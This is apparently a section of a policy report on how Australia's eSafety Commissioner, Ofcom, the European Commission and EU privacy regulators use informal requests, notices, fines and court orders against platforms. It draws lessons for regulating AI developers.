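The studies of mills and importers measured penalties, inspections and warnings of more inspections. Plain requests are harder to study because regulators seldom publish how many they make. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is an exception. It responded to a freedom-of-information request by releasing a table of what it did with nearly 125,000 complaints between July 2021 and December 2025.

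Australians can complain to eSafety about bullying of children, intimate images shared without consent, severe abuse of adults, and illegal or restricted content such as child abuse images. In an informal notification, eSafety asks a platform to review the material and lets it decide what to do. A removal notice legally requires the recipient to take the material down. A service provider notification falls between the two. It is a statutory notice about material that meets the legal definition of abuse, but it does not require removal.

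| Type of harm | Informal notifications | Service provider notifications | Removal notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying of children | 2,618 | 250 | 3 |
| Intimate images | 10,237 | 8 | 22 |
| Abuse of adults | 1,423 | 103 | 22 |
| Illegal or restricted content | 3,590 | 0 | 74 |
| Total | 17,868 | 361 | 121 |

eSafety sent about 148 informal notifications for every removal notice. Other orders in the table, such as those to delete links, raise the formal total to about 165, still fewer than one for every hundred informal notifications.

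### Why the columns don't match case for case

The ratio of 148 to 1 does not measure the share of cases that ended informally. One notification can list several web addresses, and one complaint can involve several platforms. One image can lead to more than one removal notice, because notices can go to the person who posted it, the platform or the company that hosts the site. If a notification fails, eSafety may then send a removal notice, and the same image appears in both columns.

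The ratio also depends on what the law let eSafety order. Only 640 complaints about abuse of adults met the legal definition, yet eSafety sent 1,423 informal notifications. Unless it contacted several platforms about each complaint, many of these notifications concerned material it had no power to order removed. Platforms could refuse those requests without risking a removal notice, so the small number of notices is weak evidence that informal requests were enough.

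The table leaves out a major route for dealing with child abuse images, notifications to INHOPE, an international network of hotlines that works to get such images removed where they are hosted. The *Annual report 2024–25* of eSafety and ACMA, the country's communications regulator, records 5,653 notifications to INHOPE that year. eSafety sent 1,217 informal notifications about illegal or restricted content of every kind in the same period.

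### What the success rates are percentages of

The annual report gives a success rate of 96.2% for intimate images. This is a percentage of the cases in which eSafety finished taking action, and success includes referring a case to the police, so it isn't the share of reported images that were removed. More than half of the reports concern threats to share an image, and in those cases there is nothing to remove.

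eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), prepared for parliamentary hearings, gives a narrower figure. Between July and December 2025, eSafety sent 567 informal notifications about intimate images, and 75% (about 425) led to removal. There were 3,843 reports in the same period. The removal rate is still high for requests that platforms were free to ignore.

The success rates for other harms also need careful reading. In 2024–25 eSafety received 3,406 bullying complaints, contacted a platform about 848 of them, and counted 766 of those 848 (90%) as successes. For abuse of adults, informal notifications led to removal in nearly 79% of cases, and the more formal service provider notifications did so in 66%. The formal notifications may have had a lower rate because eSafety used them for more serious material. There were only 44 of them, so the difference could also be chance.

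Results also varied by company. eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026) for the May budget hearings reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed some or all of the material after 81% of the 1,214 alerts eSafety sent it over two years. X did so after 66% of 78 alerts. Most of the failures with intimate images involved pornography sites, especially those that specialise in hacked or leaked pictures. Many of these sites have no contact address, hide where they are hosted or run without human moderators, and their business depends on such images.

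### When a request counts as a legal decision

eSafety has come to rely less on informal notifications. In this table the years run from July to June.

| Period | Informal notifications | Service provider notifications | Removal notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 3,936 | 1 | 17 |
| 2022–23 | 6,320 | 0 | 21 |
| 2023–24 | 3,514 | 1 | 24 |
| 2024–25 | 3,017 | 151 | 17 |
| July–December 2025 | 1,081 | 208 | 42 |

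The drop in 2023–24 came from intimate-image notifications, which fell from 4,547 to 863. A dispute over one post on X by a user named Baumgarten caused the later shift. eSafety decided that the post did not meet the definition of adult abuse but might break X's own rules. It used X's portal for legal requests to ask the company to review the post. The portal required a legal basis, so eSafety cited a section of the Online Safety Act. X then blocked the post in Australia and notified Baumgarten. eSafety sent Meta a similar request about Instagram and took no further action when Meta left the material up.

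In February 2025 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled that the alert to X was a decision it could review, even though eSafety had meant it as an informal request. The Full Federal Court upheld the ruling in February 2026. eSafety reads the case narrowly, saying the alert stood apart because it went through a legal portal, it cited the Act, and X acted on it. If that reading is right, an agency can still make informal requests, but it can't make them look like orders and then deny the affected person a review. Informal pressure on platforms has raised legal problems in other countries too.

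After the Tribunal's ruling, eSafety rewrote its template to state that any action is voluntary, and it used service provider notifications more. Some of this change may have happened without the ruling. eSafety also reports that more companies now act only when they receive a formal notice, and the annual report describes growing resistance from some international platforms.

The switch seems to have reduced how often eSafety contacts platforms. It sent 263 informal and service provider notifications about abuse of adults in 2024–25, but only 62 in the following six months. Notifications about bullying fell from 913 to 256 over the same periods. Both annual rates roughly halved while complaints rose. The likely reason is that a service provider notification requires material that meets the legal definition, so people whose complaints fall just short of it now get less help.

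Removal notices rose for another reason, violent footage, which was the subject of most of the 42 issued in late 2025. These formal orders can fail too. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, eSafety ordered Meta and X to remove graphic video. X had the video's official classification reviewed and lowered, and eSafety had to revoke the notices. eSafety also sent notices about footage of the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney to X and to a fringe website devoted to videos of deaths. X blocked the footage in Australia, but the website was still showing it at the end of January 2026.

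### Duties that cover a whole service

A removal notice deals with one item, while industry codes and standards require companies to run systems that prevent harm, such as tools that detect child abuse material. Industry associations draft the codes, and eSafety can write a binding standard if a draft is too weak. Breaches can cost a company up to A$49.5 million. The codes on the worst illegal material took effect between September 2023 and March 2024. The standards took effect in December 2024, but eSafety allowed a grace period until June 2025.

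That month eSafety set up an Enforcement Taskforce. By late January 2026 the taskforce had issued two formal warnings, and eSafety had seven formal investigations under way into compliance with the codes and standards.

The first warning, in August 2025, went to the Portuguese company behind OmeTV, an app that connects strangers by video. eSafety found that the app lacked measures to stop adults contacting children. eSafety then told Apple and Google that their own code required them to act because OmeTV had broken Australian law. Both removed the app from their stores, and the company suspended access from Australia. A small foreign company might have ignored the warning, but it could not easily do without the app stores.

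In September 2025 eSafety warned the provider of two "nudify" services, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. The sites drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australia and lacked adequate safeguards against making sexual images of children. The provider suspended some services in Australia. eSafety did not name the sites, to avoid advertising them.

Neither warning carried a fine, and in both cases the company left the Australian market instead of fixing the product. Australians are safer as a result, but the services may still run elsewhere without safeguards. A company with few Australian customers loses little by leaving, so these cases are weaker evidence of how a large AI developer would respond to a warning.

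Chub AI, which offers companion chatbots that simulate a friend or partner, also withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025, while eSafety was still discussing child protection with it. That month eSafety sent compulsory questions to Chub and three other companion chatbot providers, Character.AI, Nomi and Chai. The answers, published in March 2026, showed that none of the four had robust age checks and that Nomi and Chub had no staff dedicated to safety. eSafety could require the companies to answer but could not penalise the poor safeguards under the same scheme, because its Basic Online Safety Expectations are not enforceable. Separate codes that apply to companion chatbots and carry the A$49.5 million penalty took effect on 9 March 2026.

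Larger companies made changes after talks, without receiving a formal warning. The game platform Roblox agreed to stop adults from chatting with children and introduced age-verified chat in Australia in December 2025. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, changed its terms so that account holders must take steps to prevent their models from producing child abuse material. Enforcing those terms across a huge number of uploaded models is much harder than changing them, and eSafety's account includes no enforcement results.

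### Three years to punish an unanswered question

Companies must answer eSafety's formal questions about their safety measures or face a penalty of up to A$825,000 per breach. In February 2023 eSafety asked X about child sexual exploitation on its platform. It judged X's response inadequate and issued an infringement notice for A$610,500. A company can decline to pay this kind of fine, leaving the regulator to sue. X didn't pay, and eSafety went to court that December.

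X also challenged the notice itself and lost, first in October 2024 and then on appeal. The Nightly's *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban* reports that in May 2026 the Federal Court ordered X to pay a fine and eSafety's legal costs. The case took more than three years and concerned only the duty to answer questions. The messaging service Telegram answered similar questions 160 days late and did not pay its A$957,780 notice. It went to court arguing that eSafety had addressed the wrong company, then dropped the case.

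An AI developer willing to litigate could similarly delay the penalty for ignoring an information request, perhaps until it had replaced the model the request was about.

### Millions of accounts removed, most children still online

Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. eSafety prepared with talks and guidance, and ten platforms promised to comply, though some disputed that the law covered them. By mid-December they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). They blocked about 300,000 more by March.

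These figures count accounts, and many children have several, some of them dormant. In eSafety's survey of 898 parents, the share whose child had an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. But around seven in ten of those whose child had used Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok said the child still had an account there.

A larger study that follows more than 4,000 children and their families found a smaller effect. eSafety announced that the share of children with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1% after three months. The share who had recently used a platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The removal of about five million accounts therefore coincided with a drop of about a fifth in the share of children who had one. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that half of the children who still had an account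 said no platform had asked them to confirm their age.

The platforms responded to eSafety's concerns. Snapchat, Facebook and Instagram raised their age ratings in Apple's Australian app store from 13 to 16. Snap, Meta and TikTok made it easier to report underage users, and Google added age checks for some people who tried to change their date of birth. These changes cost little, but checking the age of everyone who might be a child costs more, irritates adults and drives away users the platforms want to keep.

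In March 2026 eSafety announced investigations of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, but it missed its target of deciding on enforcement for at least some of them by the middle of the year. Underage accounts that remain open don't prove a breach, because the law requires only reasonable steps. eSafety must show a court which steps each company could have taken, what they would have cost and how well they would have worked. The companies hold most of that evidence.

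The government responded by strengthening the threat of enforcement. In June, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a bill to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails. By October eSafety had wider powers to gather evidence, and its guidance gave the maximum fine as A$109.2 million. On 20 October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said eSafety was using those powers to prepare a Federal Court case over all five services, but it had not yet filed one, according to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The High Court had also listed two challenges to the law for hearing in early November, and if they succeed, eSafety may have no duty left to enforce.

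### Where a request is enough

Meta can delete an intimate image in seconds, anyone can check that the image is gone, and Meta loses nothing by deleting it. Underage users are harder to identify, and platforms make money from them. eSafety made requests in both cases, and the results differed about as much as the companies' incentives did. A request is most likely to work when it names something visible, is easy to grant, and concerns material the company has no reason to keep.

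Few of an AI developer's safety duties fit that description. A regulator can point to a missing document more easily than to a weak risk assessment, and delaying a release to repeat a test can be expensive. Even the EU's training summaries, which many developers neglected during the year without penalties, fit it only partly. A detailed summary could help authors who want to sue over the use of their work, so a developer has a reason to keep the summary vague.

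## What do the British and EU online safety records show?

In its programme on file-sharing sites, Ofcom demanded that a group of similar companies install perceptual hash matching for known images of child sexual abuse. Their outcomes are easy to compare because they all faced the same demand. This demand was harder to meet than eSafety's requests to delete an image, and outsiders can't easily check whether a service has installed the technology.

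### Eleven file-sharing services

Ofcom opened the programme on 17 March 2025, the day the duties on illegal content took effect. Two weeks later it sent compulsory information notices to services that seemed to pose particular risks. Each service had until 1 May to explain how it found and removed known abuse images and to hand over its risk assessment. By September 2026 Ofcom had published the outcomes for eleven services.

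| Outcome | Services | What Ofcom did |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their systems | 1Fichier, Gofile, Pixeldrain, Transfer.it | Settled without an investigation |
| Became unavailable in the UK | Krakenfiles, Nippyshare, Nippyspace, Nippydrive, Nippybox, Yolobit | Investigated, then closed the cases |
| Resisted | Im.ge | Investigated, and fined it £20,000 for not answering; case still open |

Whether Ofcom settled or investigated depended largely on the companies' willingness to talk. It suspected all seven services it began investigating in June 2025 of failing to answer an information notice properly. It settled with the four that changed their systems because, it said, they had engaged with it. Those four cases are therefore weak evidence of what an informal approach would have achieved with the other seven.

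Ofcom's *Wojtek's compliance assurances* (2025) describes the settlement with Wojtek, Gofile's provider. Wojtek revised its estimate of how likely offenders were to use the service. After discussing the different kinds of hash matching with Ofcom's staff, it confirmed that it had installed a suitable one. As with Mega, Ofcom relied on the company's confirmation and promised to keep monitoring. The notice gives 13 October 2025 as both the opening and the closing date, although the talks must have started earlier, so it doesn't show how long such a settlement takes.

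Ofcom noticed Pixeldrain because two services under investigation were redirecting their users to it. Ofcom doubted that Pixeldrain was managing the risk either. After talks, its provider rewrote the risk assessment and installed hash matching. Had Ofcom looked only at the services on its original list, it would have counted two departures as successes while the users continued on Pixeldrain.

### Does leaving the UK count as compliance?

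Ten of the programme's eleven cases were resolved if we include the six in which the service became unavailable, but four if we count only those that led to a safer service.

Ofcom closes cases against services that have withdrawn from the UK because UK users are now less likely to see illegal material and because it has more pressing work. It keeps checking whether the services have returned and reserves the right to reopen the cases. Since the Act protects people in the UK, this is a reasonable use of limited staff.

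But users can easily get around a block on UK internet addresses with a VPN, a tool that makes them appear to be in another country. An online suicide forum, the target of Ofcom's first investigation under the Act, blocked UK visitors but displayed messages promoting ways around the block. According to Ofcom (2025), the forum removed those messages after further contact, and Ofcom kept the case open to check that the block stayed in place.

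The departures also hurt lawful users. TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026* notes that Krakenfiles and Nippydrive offered end-to-end encryption, which stops the provider from reading files. It quotes a critic who feared that people in the UK would lose access to any storage with that protection. A service's departure also does little for the children in the images if the service keeps hosting those images for everyone outside the UK, though Nippybox and Yolobit seem to have gone offline more widely.

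Withdrawal from the UK would often protect people even less for AI models than for file-sharing sites. A file-sharing site harms UK users mainly through the files they can open on it. If a developer withdrew an AI model from the UK, someone abroad could still use it to attack a British company's computers. A regulator that counted the withdrawal as compliance would then record a success, although the risk would be much the same.

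### The price of not answering

Im.ge is the best-documented case of a service that ignored the informal route. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Im.ge and its compliance with duties* (2025) records the steps:

- April 2025: Ofcom sends an information notice, and Im.ge does not reply.
- June 2025: Ofcom opens an investigation.
- December 2025: Ofcom fines Im.ge £20,000 for ignoring two notices and adds £100 a day for up to 60 days.
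- February 2026: Ofcom provisionally finds that Im.ge has no adequate risk assessment.
- March 2026: Im.ge submits a risk assessment, almost a year after the legal deadline.
- July 2026: Ofcom withdraws its provisional notice because the facts have changed, and issues a new one that calls the assessment inadequate.

The case was still open in November 2026. Im.ge could owe at most £26,000 for not responding, and the daily penalty had already run out when it sent the assessment. The late assessment also delayed Ofcom, which had to start its provisional findings again.

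Pornography sites gained less by staying silent. By May 2026 Ofcom had widened at least eight of its investigations into age checks because the company had not fully answered an information notice. Ofcom could still prove the age-check breaches, since anyone can visit a site and see whether it checks ages. But outsiders can't see whether a file-sharing service compares uploads with a list of abuse images, or whether its risk assessment is any good. Most of an AI developer's safety work is similarly hidden, so a regulator of AI needs a penalty for silence that leaves the developer worse off than an honest answer would.

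The Online Safety Act also lets Ofcom decide the outcome of a risk assessment itself. Ofcom proposes to treat Im.ge as if the company had rated its own service high risk. Im.ge would then face the duties that come with that rating, whatever it wrote in its own assessment. This power reduces what a company can gain by staying silent or understating its risks.

### Thirty-one fines and two payers

The fine on Im.ge was one of 31 that Ofcom had imposed under the Act by 6 October 2026. The fines totalled over £7 million, against 11 providers, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee. Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

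Ofcom's punishments look much more frequent if you count fines rather than companies. It has issued 31 fines to 11 companies, nearly three each, because it usually fines a company separately for the safety breach and for ignoring its questions. Those 11 are about one in 9,000 of the more than 100,000 companies it regulates.

Enforcement has grown quickly, but payment has not kept up. In March 2026 a minister reported eight fines on five providers, totalling about £2 million, in answer to a parliamentary question headed *Online Safety Act 2023*. One provider had paid, one was appealing and the others still had time to pay. Seven months later the number of fines had almost quadrupled, but only two providers had paid.

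Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply dated 18 August, reports £6.1 million in fines up to June on companies that were overseas or of unknown location. Ofcom refused to release how much of that it had received, saying the law forbids it to disclose information about particular businesses. Seven weeks later it gave Parliament the overall figure.

#### Why the fines go unpaid

Ofcom concentrated at first on small services that posed particular dangers, most of which operate from abroad. If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs to seize them. Otherwise, Ofcom has to find people or property in another country and hope that a court there will recognise a British judgment. Griffiths adds that some providers have deliberately set themselves up to avoid enforcement, for example by incorporating where the company register reveals little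 about them.

For such a company, paying a fine is close to voluntary. It has more reason to fear a court order that cuts it off from payment services, advertisers or British internet users. But Ofcom can ask for that order only while the service is breaking its duties. If the service blocks UK visitors or fixes the problem, Ofcom loses the option, even if the company never pays the fine.

Griffiths suggested changes that would close most of these gaps:

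- Courts could make orders against services that have left the UK but could easily return.
- Failure to pay a fine would be enough for an order.
- Ofcom could get an urgent interim order on reasonable suspicion. At present it needs nearly as much evidence as for a full order.
- An order could extend to copies of a site without a new hearing.
- In urgent cases, Ofcom could require a company to act without going to court first.

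All but the last would strengthen the court order and leave the fine as it is, which suggests Ofcom thinks the order gives it more leverage than the fine.

### Companies that complied but did not pay

Many of the fined companies did what Ofcom wanted. The five largest pornography and age-check cases make up about two thirds of the total value of the fines. Most of the details come from Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025).

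| Company | Fine for missing age checks | Fine for not answering | What happened on its sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVS Group | £1,000,000 | £50,000 | Age checks on all the sites Ofcom investigated within two weeks of the fine |
| Kick Online Entertainment | £800,000 | £30,000 | Age checks after the provisional decision, before the fine |
| 8579 LLC | £1,350,000 | £50,000 | One site still without checks when Ofcom issued the fine; others changed operator |
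| Youngtek Solutions | £500,000 | £100,000 | Breach ended eight months before the fine |
| Operator of Xgroovy | £700,000 | £30,000 | Age checks in place by the day of the fine |

On 4 September 2026 Ofcom (2026) announced both results of the last case, the £730,000 fine and the new age checks, in the same headline. Figueiredo (2026) identified the site in *File-sharing site agrees CSAM safeguards to avoid UK probe; porn platform fined*. The site's operator had earlier ignored an information notice that Ofcom sent twice.

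None of these five companies can be among the two that had paid by October, because each owed far more than £135,000, though Ofcom had fined Xgroovy's operator only a month earlier. So at least AVS and Kick changed their sites without paying. Since money can't have been the reason, they most likely wanted to keep their British visitors and feared a blocking order.

Late compliance helps the children the rules protect but weakens deterrence. A site can run without age checks, install them just in time to avoid a blocking order, and leave the fine unpaid. AVS was in breach for more than four months after the duty began and Kick for five. Another site that knew how those cases ended would have little reason to comply earlier.

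#### When the website changes hands

The case of 8579 LLC, which received the largest of the five fines, shows another weakness. In February 2026 Ofcom noticed that several of the company's sites now named a different company, Reply Buzzer, as their operator. Ofcom fined 8579 anyway and opened an investigation into Reply Buzzer the same day. Reply Buzzer then missed the deadline for an information notice too. *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) compares this case with Kick's, where the breaches were much the same but the site fixed the problem. In both cases, Ofcom demanded a full list of the company's pornographic sites.

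Youngtek's fine is the clearest sign that a company can be penalized for a breach it has since fixed. Its sites lacked proper age checks for two months in 2025, and Ofcom fined it in May 2026. Yet Ofcom closed its case on the chatbot site Joi.com without a finding after the company added age checks. Youngtek had also ignored a request for information, which may explain the different treatment. Other companies would find it hard to predict whether fixing a breach late will spare them a fine.

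#### Whether children see less

The number of sites with age checks is a better measure than the number of fines, but it does not measure harm. According to Reed Smith's summary of Ofcom's research, most children said they had come across harmful material online within a four-week period. Nine months into the duties to protect children, Ofcom detected no significant improvement, which it called "concerning". In a separate test of ordinary search engines and AI search tools, 20.3% of searches for pornography returned links to sites that seemed to have neither age checks nor a UK block.

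These results mean that Ofcom's list of improved sites can grow while the average child notices no difference. They don't show that the age checks failed, because harmful content covers much more than pornography and nine months is a short time.

Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, and they tend to have UK assets that Ofcom could seize if they didn't. The same should hold for the biggest AI developers if the European Commission fines them. A small company that puts a modified open model online from an address nobody can find would be more like 8579.

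### X's promises on hate and terror content

Ofcom's dealings with the largest platforms have so far produced promises and investigations. In December 2025 it started a programme to check how they handle reports of illegal hate and terrorist content, and asked campaign groups and experts for evidence. Five months later X made public commitments, which Ofcom (2026) accepted on 15 May:

- X will review reports of such content within 24 hours on average, measured over three months.
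- It will review at least 85% of them within 48 hours.
- It will block UK access to accounts reported for terrorist content if it finds that a banned terrorist organisation runs them.
- It will talk to expert groups about its reporting system, because some could not tell whether X received or acted on their reports.
- It will send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

Observers disagreed about why X made the commitments. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms deal with such content, credited constructive dialogue. Good Law Project, a campaign group that had complained to Ofcom about X, thought X had "buckled" under the threat of massive fines and a formal investigation. Ofcom was already investigating X over the Grok chatbot, and that investigation also covered X's handling of illegal content more generally. Because X was negotiating under threat of enforcement,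 its commitments can't show what dialogue achieves without that threat.

The targets measure how quickly X reviews a report, not whether it decides correctly. Good Law Project mistakenly described them as removal times, but a report that X reviews in an hour and wrongly rejects counts towards the target just like one that leads to a removal. The targets also allow long delays for some reports. If X receives 1,000 reports and reviews 850 of them in ten hours each, it can take more than four days on average over the other 150 and still meet both targets.

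The first quarterly report, in October, supported this. X met its targets, and its reviews seemed faster than in the evidence Ofcom collected early in the year. But according to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*, Ofcom doubted that X's removal tools work well, because content X had taken down seemed to reappear. Expert groups gave mixed accounts of whether X was staying in contact with them. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported Ofcom's conclusion that serious concerns remained.

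Ofcom plans to check X's figures with tests of its own, which it did not promise in the published settlements with the file-sharing services.

### Large companies talk and sue at the same time

On 6 October 2026 Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Meta adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants, a new feature, before launching it. This is one of the online safety cases closest to what AI regulators will face, because developers of advanced models also have to assess risks that nobody has yet observed in use. A finding against Meta would help to show how much assessment a regulator can require before a launch.

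Two weeks later Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told members of Parliament that Meta was engaging with Ofcom "despite suing us three times", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Cheshire described everything from early contact to fines as a "continuum of enforcement" and said X had changed its behaviour. Meta, TikTok and X were in court that week over Ofcom's demands for detailed figures on content moderation. Cheshire said two lawyers for Ofcom faced about 50 for the companies.

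The companies argued that the demands placed an unprecedented burden on them, but the High Court rejected their case, as The Jerusalem Post's *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal battle against UK watchdog* reported. Companies can evidently hold quiet talks with a regulator while suing it, so cooperation on one subject doesn't mean they accept its powers on another. The case also matters for informal work because, if Ofcom had lost, it would have had to rely much more on what the platforms chose to tell it.

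Ofcom has added about 450 people for online safety, roughly three times the entire staff of the EU's AI Office, and Cheshire still asked for more. Cheshire said Ofcom would not take "stupid" risks on key legal cases. That is prudent, because one precedent can change later settlements a great deal.

### The Grok images

The most direct test of these methods on an AI system began in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Regulators elsewhere, including in California, opened inquiries, and the UK's privacy regulator later did too.

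X acted within days. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that X denied the allegations but said it had introduced measures to stop users from editing pictures into explicit images. Ofcom welcomed the measures on 15 January but kept its investigation open, and no regulator had made a finding by then. A company can evidently change a product quickly when the harm is public and several regulators are asking questions, but we can't tell how much of X's speed was due to Ofcom and how much to press coverage.

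The change was also incomplete. The News International, citing Reuters, reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images on request, even when users said the people in them had not consented. If Ofcom had closed the case when X announced its fix, as it did with the file-sharing services, it would have had less chance to learn whether the fix worked.

The Act covers AI chatbots only in part. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined on 3 February that xAI, the company behind Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, though it could still examine what Grok did on X. Later that month Ofcom announced a behavioural audit, in which its researchers would examine X and Grok directly, using accounts and devices Ofcom controlled. An AI regulator has good reason to copy this method, since it doesn't depend on the company's description of its own product.

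On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation into X. According to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could reach pornography on X without an age check under certain conditions. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom dropped the part of the case about protecting children, without making any finding. The rest of the investigation concerns illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom therefore ended one part of a formal case informally, using evidence it had gathered with compulsory powers.

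X's company also blocked users with UK internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornography in the separate Grok app. Punto Informatico points out that a VPN is enough to get around the block. Still, the block suggests that pressure over one product can lead a company to restrict another, since Ofcom's investigation of X did not directly cover the Grok app.

Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which must come before any finding or fine. It was still gathering evidence and aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. Cheshire told the committee that Ofcom hadn't known what Grok did until the investigation was under way. That is a fair defence of the time it took, but it also means Ofcom could not have judged in January whether X's quick fix was good enough.

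### Binding promises and fines in the EU

The European Commission's deal with AliExpress is stronger than the one Ofcom made with X. The AliExpress deal is binding for five years and has an independent trustee. X's commitments to Ofcom come with one year of reports that X writes itself, and breaking them has no automatic consequence.

The Commission has also shown that it will fine a platform. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*, a review of the last weeks of 2025, mentions a €120 million fine on X under the Digital Services Act. That is more than ten times the total fines Ofcom had imposed under the Online Safety Act by October 2026. A platform deciding whether to offer the Commission commitments now has a recent example of the fine it could face instead.

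A fine punishes conduct that the Commission has proved, and its size doesn't depend on the company's cooperation. Commitments can cover a whole system of checks for years without the Commission having to prove its case, but they start from what the company offers.

The Commission also enforces the AI Act, so its record on platforms is the best available guide to how it may treat AI developers. It fined X a little over two years after the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms. At the same pace, it would first fine a model developer under the AI Act near the end of 2028. Binding commitments could bring changes sooner, but a developer has little reason to offer demanding ones unless it expects to be fined otherwise.

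## What do privacy regulators' records show?

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018, so its regulators have a much longer record than any AI supervisor. They can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, a higher share than the AI Act allows for developers of general-purpose models. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates in several EU countries deals mostly with the regulator in the country where it has its main European office. For many of the largest technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

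### Lenient by count, severe by amount

The Data Protection Commission concluded 11,734 cases in 2025 and imposed four fines totalling about €531 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. TikTok's fine, over transfers of European users' data to China, was €530 million. The other three fines were against Irish public bodies: €550,000 for the Department of Social Protection, €125,000 for the City of Dublin Education and Training Board, and €98,000 for the University of Limerick.

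Complaints from individuals about companies that operate across borders had much milder outcomes. The DPC concluded 208 of them, and 163 ended in amicable resolution, meaning that the person and the company agreed on a fix. The DPC rejected or dismissed most of the rest. It issued decisions on only six and imposed no fines. It found no breach in two of the six and reprimanded the company in the other four, in one case also ordering it to change its policies.

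The DPC's fining rate for 2025 depends heavily on what the four fines are divided by:

- Per concluded case: about 1 in 2,900.
- Per concluded complaint: about 1 in 640.
- Per final decision that found a breach: 1 in 2.

The first rate is low partly because the DPC counts any contact that needs more than an initial answer as a case, including requests for advice. The second rate is also imperfect because two of the four fines came from data breaches that organisations reported themselves, not from complaints.

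The fines average about €45,000 across all 11,734 cases, but €66 without TikTok's fine. An ordinary Irish organisation therefore has little to fear from a fine, while a global platform could owe hundreds of millions of euros if its whole business practice is investigated. The regulator can be both lenient and severe because it handles single complaints and large inquiries differently.

### Fines that stay unpaid for years

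A court must confirm every Irish fine before the DPC can collect it. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that fines totaled about €4.5 billion by September 2026, of which companies had paid barely €20 million. That is less than 0.5%, an even lower share than Ofcom has collected under the Online Safety Act. Many of the companies Ofcom fined are hard to find, whereas the DPC's largest targets have offices in Ireland and lawyers who appeal.

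The DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024, and LinkedIn appealed. By the end of 2025 the High Court had only heard arguments on four preliminary questions, including which section of the law the appeal falls under and whether the court may consider new evidence. Investigations are slow too. The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026) reports that the DPC's inquiry into Google's use of location data began in 2020.

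In 2025 the DPC collected one fine, €125,000 from the City of Dublin Education and Training Board. The board had reported a data breach in 2018 but refused for two years to tell the people affected. It later accepted every finding, and the DPC cut the fine well below the range it had first proposed. The board is a public body and the fine went to the Irish treasury, so the money stayed within the state.

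Appeals can delay orders as well as fines. The DPC gave TikTok six months to bring its data transfers to China into line with the GDPR and ordered it to suspend them if it failed. TikTok told the High Court that complying would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars, steps it could not reverse if it won its appeal. In November 2025 the court put both orders on hold, on condition that TikTok told its users more about the transfers. By the end of June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering the suspension after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). An AI developer could make a similar argument against an order to withdraw a model, so a regulator's power to order withdrawal may take years to have any effect.

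The TikTok case also shows that a formal inquiry can rest on a company's word. TikTok told the DPC during the inquiry that it did not store European users' data on servers in China, but in April 2025, the month of the decision, it disclosed that some data had been stored there. The DPC opened another inquiry in July and inspected TikTok's offices in November. It had also checked in person in a much smaller case, visiting Sligo County Council's camera sites and control rooms before accepting that the council had obeyed an order.

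### Two thousand fines, two countries' money

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, lists the fines of 30 countries in *Clarity in action*, its annual report for 2025. The table shows a selection of these figures and averages calculated from them.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €133 million |
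| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €79,000 |
| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,000 |
| Romania | 102 | €437,000 | €4,300 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €469,000 | €865 |
| All 30 countries | 2,161 | €1,161 million | €537,000 |

(The EDPB also gives a slightly lower total, €1,146 million, in the text beside its list.)

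Ireland and France imposed 4% of the fines but accounted for 88% of the total amount, while Slovakia imposed a quarter of the fines but only 0.04% of the amount. Slovakia therefore looks almost inactive when countries are ranked by total amount, as Ireland does when they are ranked by number of fines.

It is unclear which approach deters more. In Shimshack and Ward's study, paper mills responded strongly to the fact of a recent fine and only weakly to its size, which favours many modest fines over a few enormous ones. But those fines averaged $48,000, and a company may treat €865 as a cost of doing business. The two approaches also reach different companies. A Slovak shop is more likely to hear about another Slovak shop's fine than to see itself in TikTok's position.

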